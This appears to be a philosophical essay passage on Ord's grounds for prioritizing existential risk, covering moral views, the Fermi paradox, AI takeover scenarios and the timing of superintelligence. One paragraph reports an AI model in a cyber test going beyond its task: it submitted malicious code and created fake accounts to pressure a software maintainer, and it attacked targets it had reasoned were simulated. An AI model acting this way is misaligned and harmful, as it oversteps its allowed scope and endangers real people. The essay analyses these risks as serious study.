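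Talk of virtue can still be useful as a diagnosis, the weaker of the two readings Ord allows, because it directs attention to lasting habits and institutions. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said that humanity could gain the necessary wisdom, prudence and patience only through new institutions. He suggested reserving seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for representatives of future generations. But a diagnosis can only help us work out how to protect the future, after we have decided that it is worth protecting.

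On Ord's stronger reading, civilizational virtues matter morally in themselves, so it matters why humanity survives as well as whether it does. Sandberg's example is peace. A totalitarian state can be peaceful, and so can a world in which nuclear powers are afraid to attack each other, but neither has the virtue of settling conflicts without violence. Someone who values civilizational virtue for its own sake would not be satisfied with survival through luck or fear.

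This reading makes it harder to explain why extinction would be so bad. A prudent person looks after their own future good, but Sandberg finds it hard to imagine a civilization suffering while all its members are doing fine. If a civilization has no good of its own, its prudence must mean looking after its members, most of whom may not have been born yet, and their good belongs to the ground based on the future. Alternatively, Sandberg suggests, there are excellent ways of being a civilization, such as staying cohesive and reasoning well together. He also points out that a civilization must survive to have any virtues. But a person's courage also ends with their death, and that is rarely our main reason for thinking the death bad.

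Not all virtues favour caution. Sandberg includes bravery alongside caution, and describes bravery as managing risk in a well-adjusted way. Patience can also make living people worse off, because it can mean leaving resources for later generations. And even if humanity is imprudent, we still need to work out how much it should give up for safety.

Individual virtues avoid most of these difficulties. Sandberg lists gratitude to past generations, fairness and compassion towards future ones, and love for the rest of humanity. In the 1980s the writer Jonathan Schell based his case against nuclear weapons on an extended form of parental love. Someone who did not care whether humanity survived would seem to lack some virtue, whatever we think about the value of creating new people. Ord included such virtues in his 2017 list, and the argument from virtue was arguably stronger with them.

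### Does it matter whether we are alone?

Ord's last ground is that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe, the only beings who can understand it, and the only ones who can judge right and wrong and so steer it towards the good.

Many people find it hard to believe that we could be alone among so many stars. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it comes from false precision. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets on which life begins. They use a single best guess for each factor, even though some are extremely uncertain.

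An example with invented numbers shows why this is misleading. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligent life arises around one star in a thousand, and a 50% chance that it arises around one in a thousand trillion. The average is about one in two thousand, which would give our galaxy, with its 100 billion stars, some 50 million civilizations. Yet there is about a 50% chance that ours is the only one. Sandberg and colleagues used realistic ranges for each factor and allowed for our failure to detect anyone. They put the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for our galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe.

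Ord's claim about steering the universe requires only that we are alone within the first of these ranges, since a civilization in a distant galaxy could do little to improve things here. His claim about understanding requires that we are alone everywhere, because a single other civilization would be enough for some part of the universe to understand the rest, and there may be one beyond the region we can observe. Earth might also produce another intelligent species after us, since it should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years and the most unlikely step may have been the origin of life, which has already happened.

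Even if we are alone in the universe, it is not clear what that adds to the case for prioritizing existential risk. Holt, in The New York Review of Books, remarks that Ord treats cosmic significance "with a light touch", and Ord does not explain how rarity changes the value of anything. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014), the philosopher Guy Kahane argues that the size of the universe does not make us insignificant, because empty space contains nothing of value to compete with us. On his view, if there is no other life, we may be immensely significant, though we cannot yet tell whether we are.

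Significance in this sense is comparative. If astronomers discovered a thousand flourishing civilizations in distant galaxies, we would become less significant, but each human life would be worth as much as before, and our extinction would be just as great a loss for us and our descendants. Being alone does give us more responsibility, just as the only swimmer on a beach has more responsibility for a drowning child than one swimmer among ten, but the child's life is equally valuable in either case. Cosmic significance therefore mostly strengthens the future ground, because if we fail, nobody else will create what we could have created.

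Some people will think rarity also matters in itself. They may feel that a universe in which somebody understands something is much better than one in which nobody ever does, and that any further civilization would add less than the first. This would be a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on the number of future people or their happiness.

Owen Clifton's *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* examines a similar view, that we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues. This view is meant for people who dislike the utilitarian answer, which is to maximize total happiness. They object that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to make happy people, and that a large dystopia could contain more total happiness than a small utopia. Clifton concludes, with regret, that the appeal to rational activity faces similar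 objections and has more trouble answering them. One is that "we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people".

Dystopia is also a problem for Ord's claim about understanding. A permanent tyranny with excellent physicists might understand the universe well, yet Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. His claim that we can steer the universe towards the good explains what would be wrong with such a world, but only because the tyranny would have prevented a better future.

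## Do different moral views agree on this priority, especially for AI?

Pummer's review contains the fullest challenge to Ord's claim that several moral traditions support prioritizing existential risk. Pummer accepts that a decent range of moral views agree with Ord, but thinks the range has important gaps. Ord's argument from the past appeals to duty, and his argument from civilizational virtue appeals to virtue ethics. But each represents only a small part of its tradition, and other parts may count against preventing extinction.

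### How a moral view could count against survival

The doctrine of doing and allowing, a standard principle in duty-based ethics, holds that causing harm is worse than letting it happen. Pummer imagines an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth unless we deflect it. If we deflect it, many people will have good lives, but some will have lives too miserable to be worth living. We would be partly responsible for those miserable lives, because they would result from something we did. If we do nothing, we only allow the asteroid to kill everyone. A defender of the doctrine might conclude that deflecting the asteroid is wrong, or at least much less important than it seems.

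This is hard to believe. A doctor who saves a child's life is responsible in the same way for any misery among the child's descendants, and hardly anyone thinks that counts against saving the child. The doctrine also has different implications when the danger comes from AI rather than, say, an asteroid. A company whose AI system killed everyone would have caused those deaths, and the doctrine treats causing deaths as especially bad. Nearly all the risk in Ord's estimates comes from human activity, so the doctrine probably strengthens his case overall.

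The procreation asymmetry is a more serious threat to this priority. On this view, it is bad to create a miserable life, but not in itself good to create a happy one. Suppose the future will contain a trillion people, with one in a hundred miserable and the rest happy. The 990 billion happy lives would not count in favour of survival, but the 10 billion miserable ones would count against it, and they outnumber the 8 billion people whom extinction would kill today.

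This conclusion requires that happy lives cannot make up for miserable ones, a premise that only some defenders of the asymmetry accept. If that premise is true, it also weakens Ord's other grounds. Pummer suggests that neither beauty and achievement nor a debt to past generations may justify creating so much misery. A prudent civilization might even choose to end peacefully, for instance through globally coordinated mass sterilization.

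Ord first replies that our descendants might travel through the universe relieving the suffering of alien life. Pummer objects that this would mean creating miserable lives to help aliens who may not exist. Ord's better reply is based on moral uncertainty. The asymmetry may be wrong, and if humanity survives and later becomes confident that it is correct, people can still choose a peaceful end.

Pummer answers that humanity might by then be trapped in a state that almost every moral view condemns, such as centuries of misery for everyone, with no extinction to end it early. Ord's reply therefore works only if later generations keep the power to choose and use it well. Pummer thinks the full calculation might still favour survival, though perhaps only by a narrow margin, and he does not conclude that we should welcome extinction. He also concludes that some moral questions cannot wait for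 the Long Reflection, Ord's term for a period in which humanity, once safe, would work out what kind of future is best.

### Wider agreement about dystopia

People who disagree about extinction can still agree on preventing permanent dystopia. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might welcome a peaceful end to humanity, but would be as horrified as Ord by a world of endless misery. Pummer therefore thinks that moral views agree more widely on preventing dystopia than on reducing existential risk as a whole, and that dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks. Unlike a virus, an AI system or a regime that controlled one might keep in place the totalitarian "world in chains" that Ord described to Fitch.

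The difference matters when a policy lowers one risk but raises the other. Suppose a worldwide ban on advanced AI, enforced by constant surveillance, would cut the chance of extinction from 8% to 4% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 4% (these numbers are invented). Total existential risk would fall from 10% to 8%, which gives Ord a reason to support the ban. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might oppose it because the outcome they fear most would become twice as likely.

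### Why Ord worries about AI

Chimpanzees are intelligent, but humans decide their fate. Ord told Fitch that humans have this power because of their general intelligence and their ability to learn, communicate and cooperate. An AI system that surpassed us in these abilities might take control of our future in the same way. In a 2016 survey, more than 300 machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance by 2025.

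We might still be safe if such systems had goals that matched ours. But Ord said that researchers working on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals we intend, had found it much harder than one might expect, and that some of them were among the people most worried about existential risk. Alignment is still unsolved. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, said that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

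In *The Precipice*, Ord called his argument about AI the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. In his 2024 talk, he described changes that had reduced the danger in some ways and increased it in others, and he saw no clear direction for the overall risk. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that had learned to win games and had no information about human values. Later language models were trained on roughly a trillion words of human writing, including a lot of fiction in which people judge each other's behaviour. Ord said the challenge had shifted from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care about ethics. He also thought these models did not have to be agents, so the first very capable systems might help to make later ones safe. However, Microsoft and Google had begun racing to release products, which he thought would encourage riskier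 decisions. Governments had started to take the danger seriously, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023.

In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He urges governments to prepare for an early arrival without assuming that it will happen.

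Evidence from 2026 suggests that making AI care is still a problem. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked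 in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Some experts now put the risk far above Ord's 1 in 10. In a November lecture reported in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all.

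### Extinction, loss of control and replacement

Irving's forecast concerns everyone dying, while Christiano's concerns AI systems making the important decisions and people no longer being able to stop them. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, and would end human self-determination even if we survived. AI systems could also replace us altogether and go on to flourish. Ord's five grounds apply differently to each of these outcomes.

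| Ground | AI kills everyone and does nothing worthwhile afterwards | Humans survive without control | AI successors replace us and flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Everyone now alive dies | Depends on how the AI treats people | Terrible if they kill us, little loss if we die out peacefully |
| Future | Almost all value is lost | Depends on what the AI does with the future | Little loss if their lives are good |
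| Past | Nobody is left to inherit | People inherit but cannot decide what to do with it | Depends on whether they are our heirs |
| Civilizational virtue | Humanity's recklessness destroys it | Humanity can no longer govern itself | Depends on whether humanity chose this wisely |
| Cosmic significance | Nobody steers the universe towards the good | Humans understand the universe but cannot steer it | Little loss if they can tell right from wrong |

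The five grounds agree most about extinction, but extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by an asteroid because something intelligent would remain. An AI system that killed us might go on to discover laws of physics that we had not found. Ord's claim that only humans can understand the universe would then give no reason to regret our extinction, although his claim about steering the universe towards the good still would.

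If humans survive without control, much depends on the goals of the AI. Suppose it cured our diseases and ended poverty, but made every important decision itself. Someone who cares only about harm to people now alive would have little to object to, apart from the loss of self-determination. Ord could still count this as an existential catastrophe if it permanently kept humanity from most of what it might have achieved. A chimpanzee in a good sanctuary may be comfortable, but chimpanzees as a species have no say in their future. Anyone who values civilizational virtue for its own sake would also regret even a kind takeover, since people who cannot decide anything together cannot be prudent together. (This assumes, with Sandberg, that humanity can act as an agent at all.)

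A cruel AI would be far worse, and for someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry it could be worse than extinction. Ord's reply about keeping our options open does not help here. It relies on later generations being able to end humanity peacefully if they decide that is best, which people who had lost control of their future could not do.

Ord's five grounds differ most in what they imply about AI replacing humanity. Ord has said that "our rightful heirs" could count as humanity, which fits his view that digital beings might one day fulfil our potential. His argument from cosmic significance gives no reason to prefer biological humans to AI systems that can understand the universe and tell right from wrong. His argument from the value of the future depends on whether such systems have experiences. If they don't, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness, though it might contain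 knowledge.

Our duties to past generations have less clear implications. AI systems that had learned from most of what humanity has written could preserve its poems and continue its science, so they might finish the projects that Knutzen thinks extinction would leave incomplete. But AI systems that wiped us out would have a poor claim to what past generations left to their descendants, much as a murderer in many legal systems cannot inherit from the victim. AI systems would have a much better claim if humanity had freely chosen, after long deliberation, to hand over its future to them.

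Ord's present ground concerns harm to people now alive, so the worth of their successors doesn't affect it. If AI systems killed all 8 billion of us, nothing they achieved afterwards would make up for that harm. If humanity died out painlessly, the present ground would give almost no reason to object, even if the successors were worthless. But if the successors fulfilled humanity's potential, even a violent replacement might not be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, unless killing us meant they were not our rightful heirs.

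### How long should we wait?

The grounds also lead to different conclusions about when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped establish the study of existential risk, sets aside the interests of future generations and asks what timing would be best for people now alive. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

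In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching it immediately gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success meant 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

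Waiting can make AI safer, but some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before launch. If safety research also reduces the risk from AI by a tenth each year, his formula implies that the best time to launch, for people now alive, is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived an immediate launch. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

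Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly until AI is capable enough to launch and then pausing for a few months or years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could learn much more about safety by studying the actual system than they could by preparing in advance. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to live through a delay. Effective treatments for ageing would make waiting much less harmful.

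Someone moved mainly by the value of the future would wait much longer. The main danger of delay would then be that another catastrophe might destroy humanity first. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. If a successful superintelligence would end that risk, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits about 39 years to build it, by which time the risk from AI is about 0.3%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on this view if they lower existential risk.

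These sums assume that safety research keeps progressing at the same rate, whereas Bostrom expects it to slow down as researchers solve the easier problems. The sums also assume that a delay works as intended. He warns that a pause could move AI development to less careful countries, or require an enforcement system that leads towards totalitarianism. The risk of totalitarianism should especially worry anyone who thinks permanent dystopia is worse than extinction.

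The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, rejects Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Judging a launch by the average number of years people would live has another problem. Bostrom notes that x can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. Under the second reading, the model would justify killing 96% of the population so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, because this would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Most people who care about harm to the living would find this monstrous. If killing people is worse than letting them die of old age, as the doctrine of doing and allowing implies,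 then even people who care only about those now alive should accept much less risk than Bostrom's simple model allows.

Even so, the present ground favours a shorter delay than the others, as long as waiting continues to make AI safer. Waiting does not harm past generations, patience is one of the virtues Ord wants humanity to have, and a few decades matter little on a cosmic scale. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests treating concern for existing people as one caucus in a "moral parliament", where different moral views bargain. Its members could easily agree to fund safety research and to pause before launching a superintelligence, but they would find it much harder to agree on how long to pause, because each year would mean tens of millions more deaths.
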